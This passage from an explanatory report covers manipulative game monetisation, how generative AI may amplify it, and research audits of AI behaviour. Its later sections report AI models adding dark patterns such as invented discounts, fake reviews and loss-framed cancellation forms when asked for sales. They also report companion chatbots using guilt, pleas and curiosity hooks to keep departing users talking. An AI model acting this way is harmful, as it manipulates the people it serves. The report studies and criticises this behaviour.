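| Rounds with a real-money purchase per 1,000 players, first day | 5.7 | 6.9 |

Players with easier boards spent more in total than the control group on the first day, and their total was still higher after 30 days, although the company had expected an easier game to earn less. They needed fewer boosters, as expected, but they played more and were more willing to pay at a gate after making good progress. By day 30 they had played about ten more rounds than the control group.

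The change brought in an estimated 7 or 8 cents extra per player over 30 days, roughly a fifth of it from advertising. The estimate uses typical industry prices because the company did not share its advertising income and multiplied its player spending figures by a secret number. This adds up to around $75,000 for every million players, and the change costs almost nothing to run.

Players who had bought something before reaching level 20 brought in more than twice the average extra revenue, 94% of it from purchases. Players who had been stuck on a level for a long time played more when the boards got easier, but they generally did not spend more except at gates. A company that wanted only revenue could use these findings to decide who gets an easier game.

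### Whether players benefit too

Companies can reasonably reply that people return to games they enjoy, so a system that raises retention usually gives players what they want. The live tests partly support this. Activision's players reported less fun with looser matching, and the puzzle players who kept playing had been winning more often.

The reply is weaker where the system's aim differs from the player's. In the EA design, a player on a winning streak may face a stronger opponent because her loss would keep someone else playing. In the puzzle game, the software gave easier boards to people who had played little recently, whatever their skill, so a struggling player who played often kept the harder boards. The company also left the timers and gates in place, and the easier boards made people more willing to pay to get past them.

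Neither the records nor the trial shows whether a player enjoyed ten more rounds or wished she had stopped. Ascarza and colleagues measured rounds, returns and purchases, but did not ask players how they felt. Whether a company may secretly adjust a game, even when players like the result, is a separate, ethical question.

### Discounts, gifts and personal offers

Companies also experiment with prices. King, the maker of *Candy Crush Saga*, worked with the economists Steven Levitt and John List and others on a test with more than 14 million players. For three months, King randomly varied the discount on large purchases of in-game currency from 9% to over 70%, Game Developer reports. Revenue hardly changed. The discounts brought in almost no new customers, and most of the players who responded were already buying. Extreme discounts on large packs even put off some people who would have made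 a small purchase, according to *Economics study finds volume discounts don't increase profit* (2016).

The result counts against the idea that companies can steer spending at will, but other offers have worked better. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a six-month experiment in which researchers randomly assigned players of another free game to receive certain promotions or none. Ascarza and colleagues, whose team includes one of those researchers, report that the price cuts were highly profitable in both the short and the long run. King's experiment tested something different, the discount for buying more at once. *Results of a massive experiment on virtual currency endowments and money demand* found that players who received more free currency played more and also bought more of it. The researchers could not tell which of several psychological causes was responsible, but the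 result suggests that giving players more currency at the start can pay for itself.

A company can also choose an offer for each player, most simply by looking at how recently, how often and how much they have bought. Mobile Dev Memo's *Getting ML-Based App Personalization Right* calls personalised offers the most widely used tool for raising engagement and revenue in free games. It advises against charging people different prices for the same item, because players compare prices and object. One live test it describes raised revenue per new player by 3% for several weeks, but groups of players who were already less engaged became even less engaged.

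### Who holds the data

Nearly all of this evidence is public because a company chose to share it. King supplied the data for the discount study, as Vice's *Candy Crush Maker Works with Economists to Release Study on Discounts* points out, and the promotions experiment depended on one researcher's industry contacts. Activision published its own tests to defend a feature that many players dislike. Companies have little reason to publish trials that make them look bad, so the published results are probably skewed towards those that are flattering or commercially harmless.

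The rules for academic and company research also differ. Zendle needed approval from his university's ethics committee and every player's informed consent before asking them two sets of questions, while Activision changed the game for half of its North American players without telling them.

Researchers can ask players about gambling, debt and regret but have to rely on their memory of what they spent, while companies know exactly what each player spent but usually not how it affected them. None of the company trials above published results on gambling problems, debt or regret. A company could study both spending and its effects by inviting players to answer a gambling questionnaire and, with their consent, linking the answers to their payment records. A trial of spending limits would probably take little staff time too, since King's discount experiment took only a small number of staff hours.

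## How generative AI could amplify these mechanics: the argument and what companies report

The trials of matchmaking, difficulty and discounts used prediction models and A/B tests, not generative AI, so anyone who argues that generative AI will amplify these mechanics has to explain what it adds. The argument has five claims, some much better supported than others. In the table, "observed" means someone has counted or recorded the thing happening, "announced" means a company reports or advertises it, and "conjectured" means it rests on reasoning alone.

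| Claim | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Building a game with such mechanics gets cheaper and takes less skill | Observed for games in general, conjectured for gambling-like ones |
| Companies can make and test endless variants of events, offers and art | Announced |
| Each player can get a tailored version | Observed with older software, announced for generative AI |
| Characters that converse can form attachments and make sales | Conversation observed in a few games, attachment and sales conjectured |
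| Fewer people who might object take part | Announced as a saving, conjectured as a loss of restraint |

### What Google Cloud told the industry

Google Cloud, which rents computing power and AI models to other companies, has made the commercial case most openly. Its director for games, Jack Buser, gave a talk at the Game Developers Conference on 10 March 2026. In the programme entry for the talk, *Build "Living Games" with AI*, Buser (2026) promised that generative AI "closes the loop between player behavior and content creation". In ordinary live operations, staff look at what players did, decide what to add and make it. In Google's version, AI does much of this work, so the game can react quickly.

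In *Big Tech openly wants to manipulate us with AI*, an opinion piece for PC Gamer, Wilde quotes a more specific promise from Buser, who told the audience that AI can "predict churn before it even happens" and adjust both gameplay and offers in near real time. Buser also wanted marketing to feel like part of the game. Wilde objected that players would not see these adjustments, which are meant to keep people playing and spending when they were about to stop. He had no strong objection to the other uses in the talk, such as debugging and catching cheaters.

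Buser was selling a product, and the remarks Wilde quotes include no trial results. They show what Google wants to offer but not how it affects players. The idea is plausible, though, because the puzzle game that Ascarza and colleagues studied already identified players who were drifting away and changed their boards. That earned the company a few extra cents per player, which is useful but far from control over what people do.

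Google is well placed to spread such tools. Buser said in an interview after the talk (Mobilegamer.biz, *What players don’t realise*) that all ten of the highest-earning game companies are Google Cloud customers "to some degree". Some may only store data there.

### Cheaper to build

The first claim has the best evidence. *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026) cites estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower that annual launches of new apps in Apple's App Store fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then rose by 30% in 2025, to nearly 600,000. The likely cause of the rise is "vibe coding", which means describing a program to an AI model and letting it write the code. In the first quarter of 2026 the count was 235,800, up 84% on the year before. *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (Sellers, 2026) gives about 560,000 for the first half of the year, which implies about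 324,000 in the second quarter.

Those figures cover every kind of app. The research firm ATTN Economy counted 181,000 mobile game releases in the six months to May 2026, according to TechNews' *量增不等於質變，AI 讓手遊變多卻沒有變得更好* (2026). Releases rose by 118% on iPhones and 73% on Android phones.

Many of the makers seem to be newcomers. Naavik's *Is the era of mobile AI slop games here* counted publishers as new if they had not released another game in the previous 12 months. Between March 2025 and February 2026, the number of new publishers grew by 21% on iPhones and 82% on Android, while the number of returning publishers fell by 7% on iPhones and rose by 17% on Android. This fits the idea that building a game now takes less skill, although an experienced developer with a new account would also count as new.

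Vendors report time savings on individual development tasks. *A new era of gaming* (Buser, 2026), a post on Google Cloud's site, describes an add-on by Élisa Interactive for Roblox, a platform where users build games for one another. The add-on lets people furnish a 3D scene by typing requests, which the post says cuts the time for a typical scene from 17 minutes to under 20 seconds. Another Google Cloud customer, Dreamlands, turns a written description into a 3D world in minutes. Gizmodo's *Meet the Google Exec Trying to Convince a Skeptical Gaming Industry* reports that Google is also offering studios Genie, its model for generating interactive worlds.

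AI agents, models that carry out a series of steps on their own, are best suited to building small browser games. Smith (2026), in *Playgama launches a suite of tools*, explains that these games consist entirely of code, while the major game engines rely on visual editors and file formats that are harder for agents to work with.

A loot box is easy to program. It needs a random number, a table of odds and a counter for the pity rule. A gacha game is expensive because it needs a stream of characters that people want, and enough players to pay for them. Generative AI clearly makes characters cheaper to produce, but it is more doubtful whether it helps attract enough paying players.

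### More games for the same players

For *Are the new wave of solo AI game-makers making any money?* (Mobilegamer.biz, 2026), Neil Long asked people who had emailed the site about their AI-made games how many downloads they had and how much they had earned.

| Game | Players or downloads | Earnings the maker reported |
|---|---|---|
| *38-0-0* | About 1 million | Enough to live on |
| *Calc Quest* | Over 25,000 | About $120 |
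| *Dusk Climber* | 1,000 | Nothing |
| *Goblin Card RPG* | About 720 | About $50 a month expected |
| *Sprout* | 121 | About $6 |
| *Zen Ten Match* | 74 | About $3 |

*Calc Quest* earned about half a cent per player, compared with roughly $33 per download for *Genshin Impact*. The maker of *Dusk Climber* spent $1,500 on AI tools. A retired tennis professional sold about $3,000 worth of *Tennis Tycoon*, which had cost him thousands of dollars in AI fees. The one real success, the football game *38-0-0*, reached the top of the UK App Store chart, and its maker also runs a marketing firm. These developers wrote to a trade site for publicity, so they are not a random sample, and a developer with a quiet hit has less reason to write. But their replies suggest that making a game cheaply does not make it cheap to attract players.

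App Store figures suggest the same. Mendes (2026) reports in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* that the number of new apps doubled in the first half of 2026, while downloads rose by only 2%.

Economists have measured a similar gap between writing software and getting people to use it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. Coding activity rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, 140% with agents that work alongside the developer, and 180% with agents that work alone. According to MIT Sloan's account of the study, the 180% increase shrank to 50% for projects and 30% for releases. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps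 but no increase in total use.

They explain this with weak links. Releasing software takes several kinds of work, and speeding up one of them helps only until the others hold things up. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that AI can replace human effort only to a small degree. As a simplified illustration, suppose output depends equally on AI work A and human work H, both starting at 1. The standard formula for this elasticity is:

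output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A rises by 180% to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by about 24%. Even if A rises without limit, output rises by only 26%. The equal weights are invented, but the example shows how a large gain in coding can produce a modest gain in finished software. For a game, the human part includes working out whether it is fun and getting people to notice it.

The App Store is growing much faster in 2026 than the "moderate" rise in the study, so releases may be catching up with coding. The evidence on use has not changed. Mobile games took in $19.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 4.5% less than a year earlier, while revenue from other apps grew by 14.6%, according to Sensor Tower figures in Schwarzenbach's *App Store-Umsätze* (2026). In October, PocketGamer.biz listed a report by the investment bank Aream & Co in which spending inside mobile games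 was down 7% and no new release had entered the top-grossing charts that year. In December, Mobilegamer.biz's *Data digest* (2026) reported that *Grand Theft Auto VI* had reduced downloads, a sign that games compete for the same limited hours.

Buser (2025) makes a similar point in *Ready player infinity*, a piece of Google sales material, writing that more than half of all playing time goes to games at least six years old. This is a strong objection to the simplest version of the argument, that more games with loot boxes mean more people buying loot boxes. The counts above also can't show that loot boxes, streaks or energy timers have become more common, because they don't separate games with these mechanics from other games.

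The objection is weaker against the next two claims, which are about what happens inside games that already have players. If those games are losing revenue, their owners have more reason to try anything that might raise spending per player. That pressure could lead to better games or to more aggressive selling, and we can't tell which from the revenue figures.

### More variants than a company can test

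Live operations need a lot of art. Buser told Mobilegamer.biz that many mobile companies feed a "brand bible", a document that defines how their game looks, into Google's tools, which then produce images for the next event, season or social media campaign. He also said that Capcom, a Japanese publisher, uses Google's models to generate thousands of ideas for background objects such as pebbles and to pick the best for the art director to consider.

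In October 2026 Playgama, which distributes browser games, launched tools that let a developer ask an AI agent to publish a game. The game then records what players do, and the agent analyses the records, changes the game and publishes it again. Smith's article draws on the company's press release and gives no results.

AI is also moving into advertising. *Higgsfield launches playable game ads built with AI* (Takahashi, 2026) describes a service for business customers that uses AI to make playable ads, short interactive advertisements of the kind game companies use to attract players.

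All of this is announced, not measured. A simple model can still show how much a company might gain from more variants. Suppose it makes many versions of an event, and their effects on next-day returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the company could always identify the best one, it would do better than the average version by about:

- 1.5 points with 10 versions
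- 2.5 points with 100 versions
- 3.2 points with 1,000 versions

The first hundred variants are worth having, but each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and "endless" variants are worth little more than a few hundred.

Identifying the best version is also harder than making it. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, testing 100 versions against the current one takes about 374,000 players to detect a 10% rise in next-day return rate, from 30% to 33%. Detecting a 5% rise takes four times as many, or about 1.5 million. Even if none of the 100 versions were better than the current one, two or three would still pass the usual test by luck.

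Bandit algorithms show bad versions to fewer players, but they still need players to learn from. A game like *Zen Ten Match*, with 74 players, has too few to test anything this way. A publisher with tens of millions can test many versions, so cheap variants mainly help companies that already have large audiences and good data on their players' behaviour.

### A version for each player

Vendors use the word "hyper-personalization" for two things. In the first, the player asks for something. The studio 10Six Games designed *YOU vs Zombies* so that players describe a hero, such as a fire-breathing ballerina, and Google's models create the character in the studio's own style. Susan Cummings, who runs the studio, calls this hyper-personalization in Buser's post. In the second, which is the kind Wilde criticises, software monitors the player and changes the game without telling her.

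Companies were already doing the second kind with older software, and some may be doing more of it than they disclose. In autumn 2026 a data scientist, Ayo Omolewa, began posting videos in which he decompiles popular phone games, turning the released apps back into something close to readable code. Mobilegamer.biz's *This creator says he decompiled Block Blast, Candy Crush and Subway Surfers* (2026) describes the first videos. Omolewa alleges that *Subway Surfers* tracks 158 facts about each player to decide which items, prices and ads to show. He also alleges that *Candy Crush Saga* measures how close a player came to winning each level and uses the result to choose which offers to show them. If he is right, the game uses the near misses that Larche and colleagues studied to decide what to offer players in its shop.

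A second batch of claims appears in Mobilegamer.biz's *New ‘decompilation’ videos allege Monopoly Go borrows from slot machines* (2026). According to Omolewa, the puzzle game *Royal Kingdom* charges players who run out of moves $0.99 to continue if they have never paid before and $6.99 if they have. He says that after a player spends $99.99, the cheapest offer in the shop rises from $1.99 to $54.99. He also reports a hidden rule that makes the game supply non-matching pieces. Over 400 games on a single level, his win rate was 52% without the rule and 12% with it, which would raise the average number of attempts per win from about two to about eight.

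He says the pity counter for *Monopoly Go*'s sticker album switches off when only nine stickers are missing. In his simulation, the first 189 stickers take about 3,500 packs and the last nine take about 12,700, so 5% of the album accounts for 78% of the packs.

Nobody has independently verified these claims, and the companies had not replied when Mobilegamer.biz published its articles. A label such as "NearMiss" in a game's code, which Omolewa also reports, does not show what the feature does or whether the company has turned it on. None of the techniques he describes needs generative AI. The randomised trials in the previous section show that companies could set prices and difficulty for individual players. If Omolewa is right, they already do, and generative AI adds to an existing practice.

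The older systems choose among options people prepared in advance, such as two discounts or three levels of difficulty. *AI-Native Games* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction between earlier adaptive games and generative models. The zombie shooter *Left 4 Dead*, for example, adjusts the number of enemies and the supply of equipment to how the players are doing, but only within limits its designers set. A generative model can interpret what a player types and produce something no designer wrote. In a game's shop, it could write the sales message or draw the featured hero to suit one player's taste.

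It is unknown whether this would increase sales. King's discount experiment hardly changed its revenue, so a company cannot assume that a new way of presenting an offer will persuade more people to buy.

Generated content is also harder to control than a setting. *Large Language Models in Game Development* (Johnson, Thethi and colleagues, 2026) describes two games that seven Canadian students built around language models, which generate text. In one, players uploaded their study notes and fought monsters by answering questions the model wrote from them. This made the game more varied and personal, but some questions marked medium or hard were easy, and one arithmetic question had no correct answer among its options. The evidence is thin because it consists of five students' reflections on their own work, without tests by outside players.

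Errors of this kind would matter more in a game that sells random draws. A company that publishes a 1% chance of winning an item and guarantees it at draw 90 has to deliver exactly that. Ordinary code does this reliably, so companies will probably use it for the draw and use generative AI for the art, text and timing around it.

### Characters that talk

An AI character that remembers a player and talks to her might keep her coming back in a way that a login calendar cannot. It might also promote items for sale, such as a new outfit for itself. This claim has the least evidence of those in this section, though it is easy to believe.

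Vendors do promise conversations with game characters. In Capacity's *Why telcos can't afford to ignore gaming*, Buser describes the "smart NPC", a non-player character (one the game controls) that can hold conversations in natural language using generative AI. Google Cloud's post gives the example of *Colony*, a survival game in which each player works with AI characters that have lasting memories, personalities and ambitions. These characters keep socialising and gathering resources while the player is away.

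That last feature resembles the mechanics PEGI calls play-by-appointment, because something will have happened by the time the player returns. But the post does not describe the characters selling anything, and it gives no figures on attachment, return visits or spending.

Few games yet depend on such characters. Xu and colleagues examined 98 candidates and kept 53 games and prototypes in which generative AI is essential to play. Most centre on stories or on getting information out of characters, and games about relationships or companionship are among the less common kinds. That count probably understates the role of AI companions, because it excludes role-play chatbots and games in which talking to characters is optional. Players could easily become attached to characters in both.

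Munk, Valdivia and Burelli (2026) write in *High-quality generation of dynamic game content via small language models* that large language models still have "very limited application in commercial video games". The reasons they give are that the models lose track of complicated stories, have unpredictable costs for the studio or the player, and usually run on remote servers. This means a single-player game needs an internet connection, and its features can break if the provider retires the model.

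Cost may matter most for engagement. An extra hour of ordinary play by a free player costs a company almost nothing, but an hour of chatting to an AI character uses computing power that someone has to pay for. The company therefore has less reason to prolong free conversations and more reason to charge for them, by the message or by subscription.

Munk and colleagues are working on a way around this. They trained a small model to write insulting medieval posters about rival characters, in a game where reputation decides who can raise an army. The model needs little enough memory to run on a player's own computer, and it tries again whenever a separate set of checks rejects a poster. It usually produced an acceptable one within about five seconds. Writing a poster is much simpler than simulating a friendship, but if small models become able to hold a conversation, the cost of a talkative character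 will drop close to zero.

### Who is left to object

Buser presents the fifth claim as a benefit, saying in the Mobilegamer.biz interview that companies get images for their next event "without endless art reviews and countless people sitting there". Playgama's cycle goes further, because an agent reads the data and makes the changes. Companies are therefore advertising smaller teams and less review.

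Those teams may not have stopped anything. People designed and approved all the loot boxes and energy timers described so far. In the lottery market that Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues set up, most sellers chose a misleading presentation when they could. An artist who reviews an event banner checks whether it looks right and has little say over the odds.

Individual developers sometimes make a difference. Wilde gives the example of *Balatro*, one of the best-selling PC games of recent years, whose maker dislikes gambling and in-game purchases. AI tools give more people the freedom to make games their own way, including people without his scruples. An AI agent asked to build such mechanics could also refuse or raise a concern, as a colleague might, and researchers can test directly whether it does.

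Long reports that the spread of AI-made apps has also slowed an outside check on game companies, the reviews that app stores carry out before a game goes on sale. But he also says the new tools have made it easier to reverse-engineer successful games, which is how Omolewa's allegations reached millions of viewers. Rivals can learn from the same code, and Long says the copying of games has become more aggressive.

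### Unpopular, and possibly better

Dislike of AI could hold companies back more than any colleague's objection. Mobilegamer.biz says rows about AI in games happen almost weekly, though they are quieter in mobile games. GamesBeat's *Are game devs jumping on the AI train?* reports that 30% of respondents to the Game Developers Conference's 2025 survey had a negative view of AI, up from 20% in the previous survey. That survey covers developers, and public rows are a poor measure of how many players would stop playing or paying.

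Players can reject the use of AI in a game only if they know about it, and Mobilegamer.biz reports that many studios are not telling them. In Google's survey, about nine in ten developers said they used AI. Other surveys found 40 to 50%, and Buser attributes the gap to developers' reluctance to admit it. The surveys may also have covered different groups or defined "using AI" differently, since it can mean anything from checking code to drawing the main character. Either way, hidden use makes players' dislike of AI a weaker restraint on studios, and players are less likely to notice AI in an event banner than in a character's voice.

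Buser expects players to come round once AI brings them games sooner. In his example, a studio that used to spend seven years on one game makes five, of which two are hits and three are odd, interesting games that nobody would have paid for before. The tools can be used for such projects. The maker of *Tennis Tycoon* told Long that he made the game less for money than to create something he was passionate about. The game-streaming service Antstream Arcade plans to let members create new challenges for old games by describing what they want.

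This is a good reason not to treat AI-made games as a problem in themselves. But Buser's forecast depends on the three odd games finding an audience, and downloads have barely grown while the number of new apps has doubled. A studio that can make five games cheaply still has to pay for them, and if few people play each one, it may try to earn more from each player.

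## Tests of what AI models build and say

Researchers have tested how readily AI models produce manipulative designs and messages. Some asked models to build parts of online shops and counted the dark patterns in the results. Others said goodbye to companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance, and recorded the replies.

### Shops built with ChatGPT

For *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (2024), Krauß, McGill and colleagues had 20 people with some programming knowledge use ChatGPT to build web pages for an invented shoe company. Ten made a product page and ten made a checkout page with a newsletter sign-up. Each then asked ChatGPT twice for a better business result, such as more sales of the company's own shoe. They had to state the goal and leave the design to ChatGPT. The researchers discarded sessions in which people asked for a particular button or colour, or used words such as "force".

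Six of the 20 first versions contained a dark pattern. After the two further requests, all 20 did, with an average of five per page. The most common patterns were invented discounts, prominent styling that pushed the company's own product, invented customer reviews and limited-time messages. For one newsletter page, ChatGPT suggested spin-to-win wheels and scratch cards, which would have offered customers a game of chance in exchange for an email address.

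The closest thing to a warning in the 20 conversations was advice to handle a pre-ticked sign-up box carefully "to avoid negative reactions", which is a concern about the company's reputation more than about its customers. Seventeen participants were satisfied with their page, and only four criticised its morality when the researchers asked.

The rise from six pages to 20 suggests that asking a model to increase sales leads it to add dark patterns. But the study had no group that asked for two rounds of improvement without a sales goal, so some of the rise may come from repeated requests to add things. The study also counted putting the company's own shoe first on the page as a dark pattern, though this is ordinary marketing. Invented reviews are harder to excuse, but a developer might replace them with real ones, as ChatGPT advised one participant to do.

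Krauß and colleagues also gave the prompts from five of the conversations to two other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced two to six dark patterns per page. Gemini 1.5 Flash produced zero to two, partly because it sometimes failed to make the changes it described.

### A thousand pieces of a shop

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, ran a much larger test without human participants. They asked four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3) for 15 components of an online shop, such as a search panel, a shopping cart and a banner with current deals. Each request came in three versions. One had no goal, another added nine business goals, including more sales, larger orders, longer time on the site and more returning visitors, and the third added seven usability rules, such as clear feedback and efficient tasks. They ran every combination six times,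 producing 1,080 components (4 × 15 × 3 × 6).

The models also had to explain each design, including what would make the component appear and what a customer could do with it. The components were static pages, so the explanations helped the three coders, all trained in interaction design, judge how they were meant to behave. The coders checked each component against a standard list of dark patterns, and a pattern counted only if at least two of them agreed on it.

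In all, 603 components (55.8%) had at least one dark pattern, and 330 (30.6%) had two or more. The share with at least one ranged from 46% for DeepSeek-V3 to 61% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it varied much more with the type of component requested. All 72 deal banners and 96% of membership sign-up forms had a dark pattern, compared with 6% of search panels.

The membership cancellation forms show what the coders were looking for. A typical form listed the benefits the customer would lose. Some also warned that the loss would be permanent, or that a promotional price might not be available to someone who rejoined. The most extreme forms had a "Pause Membership" button and no way to cancel. Login streaks, like these warnings, rely on fear of loss.

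Many of the other patterns were milder. The most common, with 226 of the 1,061 instances, was using colour to encourage a click. One example was a red-orange button that, according to the model's explanation, created urgency. Many people would not call a bright button on a sale banner deceptive, so 55.8% is best read as an upper estimate.

It is also unclear whether human designers do better. Chen and colleagues compared their results with an earlier survey of 11,000 shopping websites, but only on the types of patterns used. Social pressure and urgency made up 91% of the patterns on the human-built sites and 14% of those in the AI components, which relied more on layout, colour and missing information. The survey found patterns on at least 11% of sites, but this rate cannot be compared with the 55.8% because the survey examined whole websites with an automated crawler.

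### What the prompt changes

The differences between the three versions of the request are more reliable than the overall rate, because the coders applied the same broad definition to all of them. Dark patterns appeared in 52.5% of components when the request gave no goal, 68.3% when it included the business goals, and 46.7% when it included the usability rules. The number of separate instances rose from 294 with no goal to 504 with the business goals.

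The size of chance differences between two such shares, p₁ and p₂, each from n components, is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With 360 components in each version, the margin of error is about seven points. The effect of the business goals is much larger than that, but the effect of the usability rules could be due to chance.

The nine business goals were ordinary targets for an online company, and none called for deception. Two of them, time on site and returning visitors, are close to the measures that live operations teams use in games. Chen and colleagues tested the nine together, so the effect of asking for engagement alone is unknown. The coders also read the models' explanations, some of which mentioned boosting sales, so they may have guessed which components came from the business version.

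In a follow-up, the researchers had the two models with the lowest and highest rates build 216 new components of six types under three other instructions. The first told the model to avoid deceptive or manipulative design, the second defined such design in six rules, and the third listed 12 human values, such as protecting users' economic interests, informed consent and autonomy.

| Added to the request | Gemini 2.5 Pro, out of 36 | DeepSeek-V3, out of 36 | Share of both |
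|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 | 17 | 54.2% |
| Usability rules | 19 | 22 | 56.9% |
| "Avoid deceptive design" | 17 | 18 | 48.6% |
| Definition of deceptive design | 16 | 17 | 45.8% |
| Human values | 11 | 17 | 38.9% |

*Components with at least one dark pattern. The top two rows reuse components from the main test.*

The human values worked best, but all of the improvement came from Gemini, whose count halved while DeepSeek's stayed the same. The differences between the five rows were not statistically significant overall (p = 0.21), so the result is promising but needs repeating with more components.

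No prompt in the test combined the human values with the business goals. A company that wants more revenue will say so in its prompt, whatever else it adds, and the test does not show which instruction a model would follow if given both.

As of late 2026, all of these models are one or two generations old. There appears to be no published audit of the interfaces that newer models produce, and their rates could be higher or lower. Grok 3 Beta and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Chen and colleagues class as the reasoning-oriented models, had the highest rates, but Gemini also responded best to instructions.

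### Using AI to remove dark patterns

AI models can also remove dark patterns. Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Detect, Just Correct*, gave GPT-4o the code of 26 web designs, 22 of them manipulative and four fair, with the instruction "Make that less manipulative". They repeatedly fed its output back to it, ten times in all, and ran the whole process five times per design. The best results came after three rounds, when GPT-4o had fully removed the manipulation in 45% of cases and partly removed it in another 24%.

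In 16% of cases, it broke the page, for example by deleting a button or inventing a right to cancel at any time. A longer prompt with 12 extra rules raised full removal to 72% and cut serious errors to 3%. The researchers wrote those rules after seeing what went wrong on the same 26 designs, so the prompt might do less well on new ones. They ran only preliminary tests on real websites.

The method suits patterns that consist of wording and appearance, such as countdown timers or guilt-inducing buttons. The researchers left out most patterns that force or obstruct the user, because rewriting the page on the user's device often cannot fix them. Many game mechanics are of that kind. Software on a player's phone might hide a countdown, but it could not change the odds of a draw or the refill rate of an energy timer if the company's server sets them.

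### AI as an auditor

Regulators and researchers could use AI to look for dark patterns on far more sites than people can check by hand. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) tested this with an agent built on GPT-5. The agent visited the websites of companies that trade personal data and followed the process Californians use to request the data held on them. The researchers compared its findings with their own labels for 100 sites.

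With worked examples in its prompt, the agent judged correctly whether a pattern was present in 86.7% of cases. It detected 74.4% of the patterns that the human coders had found, and 12% of its reports were false alarms. These figures cover only the 87% of sites on which the agent finished the task. If the other sites had as many dark patterns on average, the agent would have found about 65% of the total (0.87 × 0.744). When it didn't finish, the cause was usually a software crash or a test designed to keep bots out.

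The agent was best at detecting patterns visible on a single page, such as unnecessary extra steps. It was worst at detecting hidden information, finding only 40.5% of cases. People also find these judgements difficult. The two human coders agreed only moderately on their first 20 sites and had to discuss their definitions before their agreement improved.

AI agents can fall for dark patterns as well as miss them. For *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) planted dark patterns on 55 live consumer websites and gave 29 people and five AI agents tasks to complete there. Both groups avoided pre-ticked options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time, but avoided guilt-inducing wording more than 85% of the time. An AI auditor may therefore be weakest at detecting the designs that people most need help to notice.

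Games would be harder to audit than either set of websites. An auditor can see an expiring offer on one screen, but would have to play for weeks, and perhaps spend money, to find out whether prices rise after a large purchase.

### Chatbots and the moment of goodbye

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and purchases, so they gain when people keep talking. Their users also sometimes say goodbye before leaving, which game players rarely do. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found goodbyes in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chatbot records. Among some of the longest conversations, the share was more than half. A goodbye is a much clearer sign that someone is about to leave than the churn predictions game companies calculate.

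The researchers then tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and said goodbye, and they recorded 200 replies per app. They classed a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at a reward for staying or ignored the goodbye. Manipulative replies made up 59% of the total for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five. The sixth app, a wellbeing service called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

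De Freitas and colleagues see this as companies exploiting the moment when users say goodbye, but the replies alone cannot establish that. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters picked at random, and on Character.ai users write the characters. A clingy reply might come from a character's description or from human conversations in the model's training data, even if nobody at the company asked for it. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay.

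To measure the effect on users, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each person then said goodbye and received one of six randomly assigned replies. They could leave at once or stay up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults only read such an exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Further messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
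|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user has not answered | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea not to leave | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is for the number of messages, and the baseline was only about one message for every four people. The most effective reply kept people 82 seconds longer. It also almost required an answer, since people had to write back to learn what the "one more thing" was.

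Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the five replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written again, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many answered politely, as they might with another person.

In a third experiment, the hint worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so it does not seem to need an emotional bond. It was also one of two replies that did not make people significantly more likely to say they would quit. Companies that dropped only the tactics that annoy customers would therefore keep the hint, which holds customers longest.

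Users may not notice the gentler tactics. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 participants paired chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in 11 situations. Participants readily objected to sexual role-play and invasions of privacy, but often saw flattery and excessive politeness as normal chatbot behaviour. A few preferred the manipulative reply because it was comforting or entertaining.

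The goodbye experiments are the best evidence here that text written by an AI model can change what people do. They measured minutes within a single session, but not whether anyone came back the next day. A game character could use the same hint, but only where players talk to characters and say goodbye before closing the game.

### The missing test on games

No published study appears to have asked AI models to design a game economy or reward schedule and then checked the result for manipulation. The closest work, *Empowering Economic Simulation for Massively Multiplayer Online Games through Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), uses AI agents to simulate an online game's economy rather than to design one. Nobody bought anything in the shop studies, so they show what the models produced but not how it would affect customers.

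The results for shops may not apply to gacha games. Colour and wording matter in a game's shop too, but a gacha game depends mainly on numbers, such as its odds, pity rules and deadlines. A model might copy the harshest games in its training data, or it might produce generous settings because it has no data on what players will pay.

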